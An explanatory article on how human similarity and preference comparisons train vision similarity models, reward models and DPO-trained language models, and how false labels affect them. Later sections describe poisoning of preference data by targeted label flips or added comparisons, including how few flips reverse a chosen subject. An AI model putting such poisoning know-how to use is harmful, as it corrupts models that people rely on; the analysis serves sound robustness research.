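# Learning from unreliable human comparisons: how false similarity and preference judgements affect trained models

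## How do models learn from human comparisons, and in what ways can the answers be false?

Learning from human comparisons is a family of machine-learning methods in which people compare options and a model is trained to reproduce their judgements. Most people find it much easier to say which of two essays is better, or which of two photographs looks more like a third, than to grade an essay from one to ten or put a number on how alike two photographs are. Engineers mainly use these comparisons to train two kinds of model. A similarity model places images or other items in a space where distance predicts how alike people find them, which is useful for image search. A reward model scores another system's outputs so that the differences between scores predict which outputs people prefer. Developers of language models then use those scores to train chatbots, a procedure known as reinforcement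 learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both kinds of model are trained as if the recorded answers were correct, but some of them are false.

In a small invented project, four annotators, Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dev, judge ten photographs of pets on sofas and ten written answers to the question "Why does bread dough rise?" The answers form 45 possible pairs. The photographs allow 360 similarity questions, since any of the ten can be the reference and any two of the other nine can be the candidates.

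### From a similarity answer to a changed model

Photograph 1 shows a cat asleep on a red sofa, photograph 2 shows a dog asleep on the same sofa, and photograph 3 shows a cat asleep on a blue sofa. Asked whether photograph 2 or 3 looks more like photograph 1, Ada picks photograph 3. This kind of question about three items is called a triplet. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) asked such questions of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each question used a reference image and two variations that an image generator had produced.

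In another version of the task, the annotator sees three items with no reference and picks the odd one out. The public THINGS collection holds 4.7 million such answers about 1,854 images of objects, according to *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024). Researchers prefer triplets to numerical ratings because people may interpret a rating scale differently, and because triplets don't require annotators to know how strong their own sense of similarity is (*Human alignment of neural network representations*, 2022).

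To learn from Ada's answer, a similarity model needs a distance. A pretrained vision model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, its features, which one can picture as an arrow. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they stand at right angles. Write Δd for the reference's distance to the first candidate minus its distance to the second, and let y be +1 if the annotator named the second candidate and −1 if she named the first. The hinge loss, the quantity that training reduces, is then

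loss = max(0, m − Δd·y)

where m is a margin, 0.05 in the work of Fu and colleagues. The loss is zero once the candidate that the annotator named is closer by at least the margin. Otherwise training pulls that candidate towards the reference and pushes the other one away. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, used the same distance and the same loss to adjust several large pretrained vision models.

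For example, suppose the features depend heavily on colour, and the arrow for the dog on the red sofa is 35 degrees from the reference while the arrow for the cat on the blue sofa is 40 degrees away. The distances are 0.181 and 0.234, so Δd is −0.053. Ada's answer has y = +1, so the loss is 0.05 + 0.053 = 0.103. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the two angles moves the cat's arrow in to 36.3 degrees and the dog's out to 38.3. The distances become 0.194 for the cat and 0.215 for the dog, so the cat is now closer, and the loss falls to 0.029.

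Suppose the file had recorded the opposite of Ada's correct answer, "photograph 2". Such a reversed record is called a flip. Before the update, the flip would have had zero loss, because the features already put the dog closer by more than the margin, and the model would have stayed wrong. After the update, the same flip would have a loss of 0.071 and would undo the correction. The effect of a false answer therefore depends on the model's features when training reaches it.

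In a real model, the step changes weights that the network uses to compute the feature lists of all ten photographs, so an answer about photographs 1, 2 and 3 also shifts the other seven. Fu and colleagues limited the change by freezing the original network and training only small matrices added to it, which made up about 0.67% of each model's parameters.

Odd-one-out answers need a slightly different loss, because they have three possible outcomes. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, compute a similarity S for each of the three pairs in a triplet and read the answer as a choice of the most similar pair, the one that remains when the odd item goes. The model's probability for the pair (i, j) is

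exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the pair the person left together. Unlike the hinge loss, this one never reaches zero, so every answer keeps exerting at least a slight pull.

### From a preference answer to a changed policy

Answer 1 explains in two sentences that yeast ferments sugar and that the dough traps the gas. Answer 2 is four fluent paragraphs long but wrong, because it says the warmth of the kitchen alone makes the dough rise. Ada picks answer 1 as the better answer.

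The usual way to turn this into a score is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores r:

P(answer 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)] = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero.

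Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard chain. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples. That model writes pairs of answers, people choose between them, and a reward model (often the same network with an added layer that outputs a single number) learns scores from the choices. With w for the preferred answer and l for the rejected one, its loss is

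loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Suppose the reward model already gives answer 1 a lead of 1. Ada's comparison then has a loss of 0.31, and it widens the gap with a force of 0.27, which is the slope of the loss. If the comparison were flipped, it would have a loss of 1.31 and would narrow the gap with a force of 0.73. The logistic loss reacts most strongly to comparisons that contradict what the model has learned so far. This helps correct the model's mistakes, but it also increases the effect of false comparisons that contradict something the model has learned correctly.

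Scores alone do not write better answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π, the language model whose behaviour is at stake, to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is a copy of the model from before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference. It is the average of log(π / π_ref) over answers that the policy generates. The parameter β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

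Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Its derivation starts from a known result, that the policy which maximizes the quantity above has the form

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

for a prompt x and an answer y, where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π / π_ref) + β log Z(x). The awkward term Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

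loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Training on a comparison makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference model. At the start, the policy and the reference are identical, so the log-ratio of their probabilities is zero for both answers and every comparison has a weight of one half. Later, the weight grows for comparisons where the policy's ordering disagrees with the label, as in a reward model. These include obvious comparisons whose labels were flipped.

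With a smaller β, the same comparisons, whether true or false, can move the policy much further from the reference. For the policy to express a 73% preference for answer 1, its odds of writing answer 1 rather than answer 2 must be e^(1/β) times the reference's odds. That factor is about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Factors this large are less unusual than they seem, because whole answers have tiny probabilities.

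### Where false answers come from

A flip looks the same in the data file whatever caused it, but the cause determines which comparisons flip and whether the flips tend to cancel out or accumulate in one direction.

| Cause | What the person knows | What the person controls |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | The correct answer, but not that a slip has occurred | Nothing about which answers flip |
| Difficulty-dependent error | Little when the options are nearly equal, enough when they are far apart | Only the effort spent on a close call |
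| Carelessness or automation | Possibly nothing, since nobody may have looked at the options | How many questions to answer, and by what habit or program |
| Shared bias | Believes the false answer to be correct | Own answers, but not the pull behind them |
| Self-interested misreporting | Own honest answer, and what the data are for | Own answers only |
| Poisoning by flips | The recorded answers, perhaps also the training method | Which existing answers to reverse, up to some number |
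| Poisoning by added comparisons | As with flips | The options, the answers and how many to add |

Random error has the simplest formal model. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced simulated annotators for testing algorithms that learn from preferences. One of these annotators works out the correct answer and then reverses it with a fixed probability ε, set to 0.1. If Ada reverses her answers at that rate across all 45 pairs, she will get 4.5 wrong on average, and she is as likely to be wrong about the easy pair, answers 1 and 2, as about the closest pair in the set.

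Difficulty-dependent errors are rare on easy pairs. Another of the simulated annotators chooses according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, with a "rationality constant" that multiplies the scores. (Lee and colleagues call it β, but it is unrelated to the β in DPO.) When the constant is zero, the annotator chooses at random, and as the constant grows, the annotator's choices approach perfect accuracy. At a constant of 1, the annotator picks the worse answer 45% of the time when the scores differ by 0.2, and 5% of the time when they differ by 3.

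These errors are much less of a problem for a reward model, because the Bradley–Terry model already assumes them. A nearly even split between two answers indicates that their scores are close. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) contrasts this with flipping labels at a fixed rate, which corrupts easy and hard comparisons alike and so produces labels that no reward function can explain. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that real annotators' errors depend on the item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts, and criticizes many correction methods for assuming a uniform rate.

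Some answers are false because the annotator is careless, for example clicking whatever is on the left after two hundred questions. Ma, Xu and Cao (2018), in *Robust Ordinal Embedding from Contaminated Relative Comparisons*, note that people answer online without supervision and that their answers become untrustworthy when a session runs too long. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) simulates the extreme case, an annotator who is tired, inattentive or has misunderstood the task, by replacing the label with a uniformly random one. With two options, a random guess is right half the time, so an annotator who guesses on 40% of the questions and gets the rest right has a flip rate of 20%.

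Fu and colleagues caught some inattentive answers with check questions in which one of the two candidates was the reference image itself. About 20% of participants failed at least one check, and the researchers discarded all of those participants' answers. A failed check is good evidence that someone was not paying attention at that moment, but weaker evidence that all their other answers were worthless.

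Attentive people can also give false answers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on survey research to argue that people with no opinion often answer anyway to be cooperative, for example when they must rate a routine greeting. People can also automate their answers. If the project shuffles the positions, a script that always clicks left is equivalent to guessing. A language model that answers in Ben's place could easily pass the check questions, and several accounts running the same model would repeat its mistakes.

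Shared bias is harder to handle than noise because people make the same errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two familiar kinds for language models: longer answers look more helpful, and people choose fluent wrong answers over correct ones. Answer 2 has both advantages, so suppose that Ben, Cleo and Dev all sincerely choose it over answer 1. Asking more people with the same biases only confirms the mistake. Ma and colleagues give an example with three pairs of objects whose true order of similarity is clear. On one comparison the wrong votes outnumber the right ones, so majority voting deletes the right ones and leaves a circular ranking that no set of distances can satisfy.

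A bias can also come and go within one person. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers labels that shift with the rater's state during annotation, and Lee and colleagues include a simulated "myopic" annotator who gives more weight to the end of a video clip than to its beginning. (What *Beyond Binary Preferences* calls "systematic shift" is a different thing, despite the name. The simulation moves each label one step up or down with equal probability, so it has no overall direction.)

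Some evidence suggests that unreliable answers are biased in one direction in practice. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from a set of harm ratings of prompts, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors alone would be unlikely to produce so large a shift. The excluded people were not necessarily wrong, though, since people who answer inconsistently may also hold different views.

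Annotators who know which answer is better may still misreport it out of self-interest. Dev sells sourdough starter, and answer 5 recommends sourdough. He knows it is only the fifth best of the ten, but he picks it every time it appears because he wants the finished chatbot to repeat it. It appears in nine of the 45 pairs, and in four of those the other answer is better. Dev therefore flips four judgements and reports the other 41 honestly. His flip rate of 9% is slightly lower than Ada's, but all of his flips raise the score of answer 5. An average flip rate doesn't show which scores an annotator's flips raise.

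Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, describe a poisoning attacker who can reverse up to K recorded preferences, including those given by other people. A targeted attacker picks the reversals that move training towards a policy chosen in advance. For the simplified class of policies that Yang and colleagues analyse, the attacker can plan with some precision, because the difference between the two answers' features can be used to calculate, before training, how strongly each reversal will push training.

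An attacker who adds comparisons also writes the options being compared. Someone could add answers 11 and 12 to the bread project and compare them only with each other, so that no honest annotator contradicts the result. Flipping existing comparisons gives an attacker less freedom, but Yang and colleagues consider it practical because it doesn't require many new preference pairs.

### Altered test inputs and differences of taste

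Two other phenomena can be mistaken for false answers. One is an attack on a finished model. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, took 12,227 triplets on which people had unanimously named the closer image. They then changed that image's pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, until a similarity metric ranked the other image as closer. Every metric they tested was vulnerable. This is also called a "flip", but only the metric's output changes. The human judgement stays the same, and the attack requires no false answers in the training data. In the pet project, this attack would mean altering photograph 3 after training, whereas poisoning would mean altering Ada's recorded answer before training.

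The other is honest disagreement. Suppose photograph 4 shows the cat from photograph 1 awake, and photograph 5 shows a different cat in the same sleeping pose. Ada judges by the animal and picks 4, Cleo judges by the pose and picks 5, and neither has made a mistake. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's argument that human similarity judgements depend on context and are not symmetric, so there may be no single set of distances that an answer could contradict. People can disagree about written answers in the same way, since one reader wants two sentences and another wants four paragraphs.

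A flipped answer is the opposite of the correct one, so the term assumes that a correct answer exists. In a simulation, the programmer supplies it. With real people, Ghafouri and colleagues observe, reward models usually learn to predict the majority's label, so a minority preference counts as an error by definition. Fu and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with 100,000 triplets and keeping only the 20,019 on which at least six people had voted and all had agreed. This gives "false answer" a clear meaning in their data, but it excludes every question on which people differ. They report that THINGS has one judgement per triplet, so nobody can tell from a single record whether it reflects an error, a personal preference or a random guess.

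Asking annotators the same question again helps to some extent in identifying false answers. Ghafouri and colleagues expect a genuine preference to stay the same when the question is repeated weeks later and when it is reworded, while an answer that reflects no real preference should change. They acknowledge that this test misses differences in how annotators interpret the question. One annotator may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive", and both will answer consistently while disagreeing about what the question meant. Detecting this requires comparing answer patterns across groups of annotators or talking to the annotators.

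## How much of real comparison data is wrong?

Real comparison datasets don't include the correct answers, so nobody can directly count how many judgements are wrong. Researchers usually report agreement instead, which is how often two people, or one person and a majority, give the same answer to the same question. Agreement on the best-known datasets ranges from about 60% to 90%, but the remaining 10% to 40% is not an error rate.

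### Agreement is not an error rate

Suppose two annotators answer questions with a clear correct answer, and each independently picks the wrong option 20% of the time. They are both right on 64% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree on 68%.

In a second hypothetical dataset, two other annotators answer questions of taste, such as whether the same cat awake or a different cat in the same pose looks more like photograph 1. In the population, 80% of people judge by the animal and 20% by the pose, and nobody makes mistakes. Both annotators judge by the animal 64% of the time and both judge by the pose 4% of the time, so they agree on 68% of the questions. That is the same rate as in the first dataset, even though a fifth of the answers there are false and none are here.

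Collecting more votes doesn't distinguish the two cases, because a hundred people would split about 80 to 20 in both. Asking the same people again would help, because the error-prone annotators would match their own earlier answers only 68% of the time, while the others would always match theirs. But repetition doesn't reveal a shared bias, which can produce perfect agreement on false answers.

If two people answer a question with two options and each errs independently at rate ε, they agree with probability 1 − 2ε(1 − ε). Setting this equal to the observed agreement rate and solving for ε gives the error rate that would account for all the disagreement if none of it came from differences in taste.

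### Agreement on similarity

Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a dataset called Levels from 473 people to test AligNet, a method for bringing vision models closer to human judgements. Each question asked five people to pick the odd one out of three images. The researchers compared each person's answer with the majority answer of the other four. Guessing would match it about a third of the time. Agreement was 61.92% when the three images came from three different categories, 65.92% when all three came from the same category (three dogs, say), and 89.21% when two came from one category and the third from another.

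Carelessness can't explain most of that gap, because the same people answered all three kinds of question. Each participant answered 330 questions, with the kinds balanced across the session, according to an early report on the project, *Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments* (Born, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024). People were also slower on the two kinds with low agreement. Born and colleagues suggest that people use individual strategies when no category boundary determines the answer.

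Researchers often treat human agreement as a ceiling for a model's accuracy, but models can exceed it. After AligNet training, the models matched the majority answer on 65.70% to 68.56% of the questions with three different categories, above the human figure of 61.92%. Muttenthaler and colleagues explain that the models came closer to the average response than individual people did. The size of a "ceiling" also depends on how researchers calculate it. If 80% of people favour one of two options on every question, the same population produces all of these figures:

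| What is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two different people | 68% |
| One person and the majority of five others | 77% |
| Share of a large group that chose the most popular answer | 80% |
| A model that always gives the popular answer, and the majority of five people | 94% |

The ceiling for THINGS, the large odd-one-out collection, is of the third kind. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) showed each triplet in sets of 1,000 to many people and averaged the share who chose the most popular answer. The result was about 68%. They say this is slightly too high because the calculation uses whichever answer happened to be most popular in the sample. Muttenthaler and colleagues use 66.67% for the same collection.

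Hebart and colleagues also showed some people the same triplet twice, at least 16 questions apart. People agreed with their own earlier answers 86% of the time but with other people's only 68% of the time, so a good part of the disagreement comes from stable differences between individuals. If 86% is the rate of identical answers and slips caused all the changes, about 7% of answers were slips. This estimate is rough. Some people may have remembered their first answer, which is why Hebart and colleagues call 86% an upper bound on consistency. Others may have been torn between two options and changed their minds without making a mistake.

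Annotators still disagree when they are told which aspect to compare. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026), annotators made over a million judgements about which of three images differed most in a named aspect, such as lighting or pose. Five people judged each combination of triplet and aspect, and the researchers dropped any combination for which three or more answered "can't tell". The paper reports a human consensus of 67.5%.

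That figure is the probability that two random draws from the votes on a question agree, but both draws can pick the same person's vote. With five votes, this happens a fifth of the time, and the draws then always match. Excluding these cases, different people agree about 59% of the time. Agreement is low partly because Wang and colleagues deliberately generated images that differed in several ways at once.

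### How many answers are careless

Some projects estimate carelessness from how people behave. Hebart and colleagues started with 5.5 million answers from 14,025 Mechanical Turk workers and excluded 14.83% of the answers, removing workers who answered too fast, repeated the same response too often, or gave more than three different ages. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* describes two smaller triplet tasks on the same platform. The researchers discarded 14% and 17% of the data, which came from people who gave the same response throughout or whose median response time was under 0.2 seconds or over 10 seconds.

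These percentages measure discarded data, not false answers. Someone who clicks at random on an odd-one-out question with three images will pick the same image as an attentive person a third of the time. The percentage discarded also depends on how strict the exclusion rule is. Fu and colleagues mixed ten check questions into fifty real ones, required a perfect score on the checks, and discarded about 20% of their participants. A random clicker would pass all ten checks about once in a thousand attempts, so the rule excludes nearly all random clickers. But if every participant were equally attentive and got 2.2% of the checks wrong, about 20% would still fail at least one. The same failure rate could therefore come from a large group of careless workers or from a small lapse rate that everyone shares.

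Even when a question has a factual answer, attentive people can get it wrong, so the error rate doesn't measure carelessness alone. In a second task, Fu and colleagues flashed images for half a second each and asked whether two of them were identical. People called 20.4% of the altered images identical. Fu and colleagues conclude that some of the alterations were too small to notice.

### What a unanimity filter removes

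Fu and colleagues built their dataset, NIGHTS, by keeping only triplets with at least six votes, all in agreement. They collected the votes in ten rounds, each adding a vote and dropping the triplets on which people had disagreed. About 81% of the triplets remained after the second round, 44% after the fifth and 20% at the end. In all, they showed triplets to people 477,964 times, about 24 times for every triplet they kept.

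Sundaram and colleagues describe the benefit as eliminating ambiguous cases on which people are likely to disagree. The filter also removes many clear questions, and it can't tell a slip from a difference of taste. The chance that six independent votes all agree shows what gets through:

| Type of question | Survives six votes |
|---|---|
| Clear answer, each person errs 5% of the time | 74% |
| Clear answer, each person errs 20% of the time | 26% |
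| Taste divides people 80 to 20 | 26% |
| Taste divides people evenly | 3% |
| Clear answer, but a shared bias leads 80% of people to the false one | 26%, nearly all with the false label |

Requiring unanimity therefore works very well against independent errors. At an error rate of 20%, about one surviving label in 4,000 would be false. But the requirement does little against shared bias, and it hides differences of taste, because a question that divides people 80 to 20 enters the dataset as if everyone agreed.

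The filter also makes the test easier. Fu and colleagues tested their similarity model, DreamSim, on held-out triplets that had passed the same filter, and it predicted 96.16% of the human choices. On the unfiltered odd-one-out questions of Wang and colleagues, it agreed with a randomly chosen annotator 50.5% of the time. Most of that drop is because the newer task has three options instead of two and DreamSim can't take the named aspect into account. Still, a model's score on unanimous questions is weak evidence of how it handles questions on which people differ.

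### Agreement on preferences

Two people guessing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons between summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports 72.6% agreement among the contractors who labelled training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and 77.3% among contractors who had labelled none of it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers agreed only about 63% of the time.

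If independent errors caused all the disagreement among the InstructGPT contractors, each contractor would be wrong about 16% of the time. Given the Anthropic figure, the crowd workers' error rate would be 37% if the researchers were always right, about 25% if both groups erred equally often, and zero if the two groups wanted different things from a chatbot.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined comparisons on which annotators disagreed and sorted the causes into four groups: unclear prompts, style, refusals to answer and annotation errors. They attributed most of the disagreements to unclear prompts or style.

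Auditors can establish that a label is false when they have evidence beyond a second opinion. UltraFeedback, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues released in 2023, contains about 256,000 answers that the language model GPT-4 scored and criticized in writing. In the first version, 2,628 answers had the top overall score of 10. Users noticed that GPT-4's criticism of some of these answers was scathing, and the maintainers acknowledged that many of them should have had a score of 1. These errors affected at most about 1% of the answers, but they gave some of the worst answers the highest score.

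### Answers written by AI

UltraFeedback used AI openly. Developers often choose AI labels because they are cheap, and these labels can match human opinion about as well as another person's labels do. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *AlpacaFarm* that their simulated annotators agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, against 66% for a person. The simulated labels were less variable than human ones, so the researchers reversed a random 25% of them to make the training data more realistic.

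Workers may also use AI without saying so. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, hired crowd workers to summarize medical abstracts and looked for machine-written text and signs of pasting. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The share could be much lower for comparisons, because people have less reason to delegate a single click than a summary, but a click leaves no text to check for AI use. Attention checks also offer less protection than they used to. An AI agent that Westwood (2025) built for *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* passed 99.8% of standard ones.

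Agreement rates wouldn't necessarily expose such a worker either. On Wang and colleagues' questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with a randomly chosen annotator 58.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues describe this as well below the human consensus of 67.5%, but it nearly matches the 59% agreement between two different people. A worker who submitted Gemini's answers would therefore agree with other annotators about as often as an honest worker does.

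## How much error can any learner withstand?

If mistakes alone explained the disagreement among the InstructGPT contractors, about 16% of their labels would be false. The same assumption gives 37% for Anthropic's crowd workers, on one reading of its figure. A training method can tolerate rates this high if the false labels are random and it has enough data, but even 1% can be too many if someone chooses which labels to flip.

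### What random flips do to a preference

Suppose a fraction p of people would prefer answer 1 to answer 2 if nobody slipped, and each answer then flips with probability ε on its way into the file. A record of "answer 1" can arise in two ways: the person preferred answer 1 and no flip occurred, or the person preferred answer 2 and a flip did occur. The share of "answer 1" in the file is therefore

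p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). Random flips shrink every preference's distance from 50% by the same proportion, but as long as ε is below one half, the option preferred more often before the flips is still preferred more often after them.

At ε = 0.2, a preference of 0.80 appears as 0.68 and one of 0.99 appears as 0.794. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, and larger gaps shrink proportionally more. The gap for the 0.80 preference falls from 1.39 to 0.75, while the gap for the 0.99 preference falls from 4.60 to 1.35, less than a third of its original size. No gap can appear larger than 1.39, because even a unanimous preference appears in the data as 0.80. A reward model trained on such data can still rank a terrible answer below a good one, but it underestimates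 the difference between them.

The order is safe only for options that people compare directly. Suppose answer 3 leads answer 9 by 4.6, while answer 4 leads answer 6 by 2 and answer 6 leads answer 9 by 2. Answer 3 is then better than answer 4 by 0.6. If annotators compare only those three pairs and 20% of their judgements are flipped, the lead of 4.6 shrinks to 1.35 and each lead of 2 shrinks to 0.99. The fitted scores put answer 4 ahead of answer 9 by 1.97 and answer 3 ahead by only 1.35, which reverses answers 3 and 4. Collecting more of the same comparisons would only make the reversal more certain, but a loss that corrects for a known flip rate would avoid it.

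### The price in data

To learn which of two options people prefer, a training method has to determine whether the true share who prefer the first is above or below 50%. With n answers and a nearly even split, the typical sampling error is about 0.5/√n. A 55–45 preference is 0.05 away from an even split, which is twice the sampling error when n is 400. If each answer has a probability ε = 0.2 of being reversed, that margin falls to 0.03, and the same confidence takes about 1,100 answers. At ε = 0.4 the margin is 0.01, and it takes 10,000. In general, this error multiplies the number of answers needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)².

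| Flip rate ε | 0.80 appears as | 0.99 appears as | Answers needed for a near-even preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.892 | 1.6 times as many |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.794 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.696 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.598 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.549 | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No number is enough |

Lopsided preferences can still be detected from few answers. By the same standard, one answer is enough for a 99–1 preference without flips, and about eight at ε = 0.2.

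At ε = 0.5, p drops out of the formula and every preference appears as an even split. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* explains that each label is then a fair coin toss, so learning is impossible however much computing time is available. For error rates below one half, Angluin and Laird proved an upper bound on the number of examples a learner needs when it chooses among finitely many rules and each label flips independently.

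When the flip rate is above one half, the answers become informative again, but only to someone who knows that most of them are false and can reverse them all. The data can't show this, because a preference of p with flip rate ε produces the same records as a preference of 1 − p with flip rate 1 − ε. If 68% of the records favour answer 1, 80% of people may prefer it, with a fifth of the answers flipped, or 20% may prefer it, with four fifths flipped. Everyone who trains on comparisons assumes that fewer than half of the answers flipped.

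Odd-one-out questions have a higher threshold because they have three options. According to *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015), the answers carry some information until two thirds of them are wrong, provided that a person who errs is equally likely to pick either wrong image.

Van Rooyen and Williamson give a general theory of how much more data a learner needs when labels are corrupted. They represent the errors as a matrix that gives, for each correct label, the probability of each recorded label. If the matrix has an inverse, a learner can compute a corrected loss whose average on the corrupted data equals the average of the ordinary loss on clean data. The corrected loss takes more extreme values, so its average is less stable and the learner needs more examples. When there are two labels and each flips at rate ε, the upper bound implies that 1/(1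 − 2ε)² times as much data gives the same guarantee, whatever the loss. The lower bound, which no training method can beat, implies a factor of only 1/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.2, the learner needs between 1.7 and 2.8 times as much data. Van Rooyen and Williamson don't know which bound is loose in general, though they report that the two bounds agree for particular losses and kinds of corruption.

The difference between the two bounds can change which annotator a project should hire. Suppose an annotator who never errs charges twice as much per answer as one with a flip rate of 20%. By the lower bound, the cheaper answer is worth 0.6 of a perfect one, so it is the better buy at half the price. By the upper bound, it is worth only 0.36, so the more expensive annotator is the better choice.

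These bounds assume that the comparisons are drawn independently from the same source as the data the model will face later, and that the chance of a flip depends only on the correct label. The flip rates can differ between the two labels. If tired annotators favour the left-hand answer, and 5% of correct "left" labels flip but 30% of correct "right" labels do, the remaining signal is 1 − 0.05 − 0.30 = 0.65. The learner also has to know the rates. A project could estimate them by including questions with known answers, but only if people err on those as often as on the real ones.

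### Where averaging fails

The formula for p′ also holds when every pair has its own flip rate, but some pairs can have rates above one half. Suppose 90% of people would prefer the correct answer 1 to the fluent but wrong answer 2 if they judged accuracy, and the fluency of answer 2 flips 70% of their judgements. The observed share for answer 1 is 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.34. Answer 2 would therefore look better after a hundred votes, and almost certainly better after ten thousand.

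An average flip rate hides reversed pairs, which are those with a flip rate above one half. If 5% of the pairs in a dataset have a flip rate of 70% and the rest have none, the average is only 3.5%, yet no number of extra votes will correct those 5%. A dataset with a uniform flip rate of 20% has a much higher average but no reversed pairs. Errors that depend only on difficulty are less dangerous, because they never push a pair's flip rate above one half.

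Averaging also reduces error only if different people make different mistakes. If five people err independently on 20% of clear questions, their majority is wrong on about 6%. But if one person runs all five accounts with a language model that is wrong on 20% of the questions and always gives the same answer, the majority is also wrong on 20%, and adding more accounts that use the same model doesn't reduce the error.

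Most preference datasets have few votes per question, so much of the averaging happens across questions. This works only if the model has to use the same parameters for many questions. In the bread project, ten scores are fitted to 45 comparisons. If the comparison between answers 3 and 4 is flipped, the two scores also depend on eight other comparisons involving answer 3 and eight involving answer 4, and the fitted scores will usually follow the majority. A model flexible enough to store each comparison separately can fit the flipped one without fitting the others any worse. With one vote per pair and a flip rate of 20%, it would reach perfect accuracy on the training data by reproducing about nine false answers along with the 36 correct ones.

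Van Rooyen and Williamson's upper bound includes a term that measures how far the learned model has moved from a starting point fixed before training, divided by the number of examples. If a model memorizes every label, that distance grows with the number of examples, so the bound guarantees very little. A large network won't necessarily memorize flipped labels, because training can stop early or favour simple explanations, but the data multipliers in the table aren't guaranteed to hold for every model.

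### When an adversary chooses the flips

Random flips can't reverse a 55–45 preference until more than half of the answers flip, but someone who chooses which answers to flip can reverse it by flipping just over 5% of them. For example, if 1,000 answers are split 550 to 450, flipping 51 of the majority's answers changes the split to 499 to 501.

A small share of a dataset can also include all of its comparisons on one subject. If 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons concern sourdough, an adversary who reverses all 1,000 changes 1% of the data, but a model that learns about sourdough only from those comparisons will learn the opposite of what people prefer. Its accuracy over all subjects might fall by one percentage point. If the honest comparisons on sourdough are split 55–45, the adversary can reverse the majority by flipping 51 of them, about 0.05% of the dataset. A model that can apply what it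 learned from comparisons of other breads may resist better.

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes the same contrast in classification theory. Many efficient algorithms can reach arbitrarily high accuracy under random label noise at any rate below one half, but under adversarial noise, the noise rate is essentially a floor on any algorithm's error.

A variation on the sourdough case shows why the floor exists. Suppose sourdough makes up 2% of the comparisons, every honest answer favours the same side, and the adversary can reverse up to 1% of all comparisons. The adversary reverses half of the sourdough answers, so the learner sees an even split. It would see the same split if the truth were the opposite and the adversary had reversed the other half. A learner that guesses at random on sourdough is wrong on half of those questions, or 1% of the total. A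 learner that commits to one side is wrong on either none of them or all of them, and all of them is 2% of the total. More data with the same proportion of flips doesn't help. A model that outputs probabilities can at least report 50% on sourdough and leave the decision to someone else.

These limits assume an attacker who can see the data and target a particular subject. They don't predict the effect of careless annotators, even those with the same overall flip rate.

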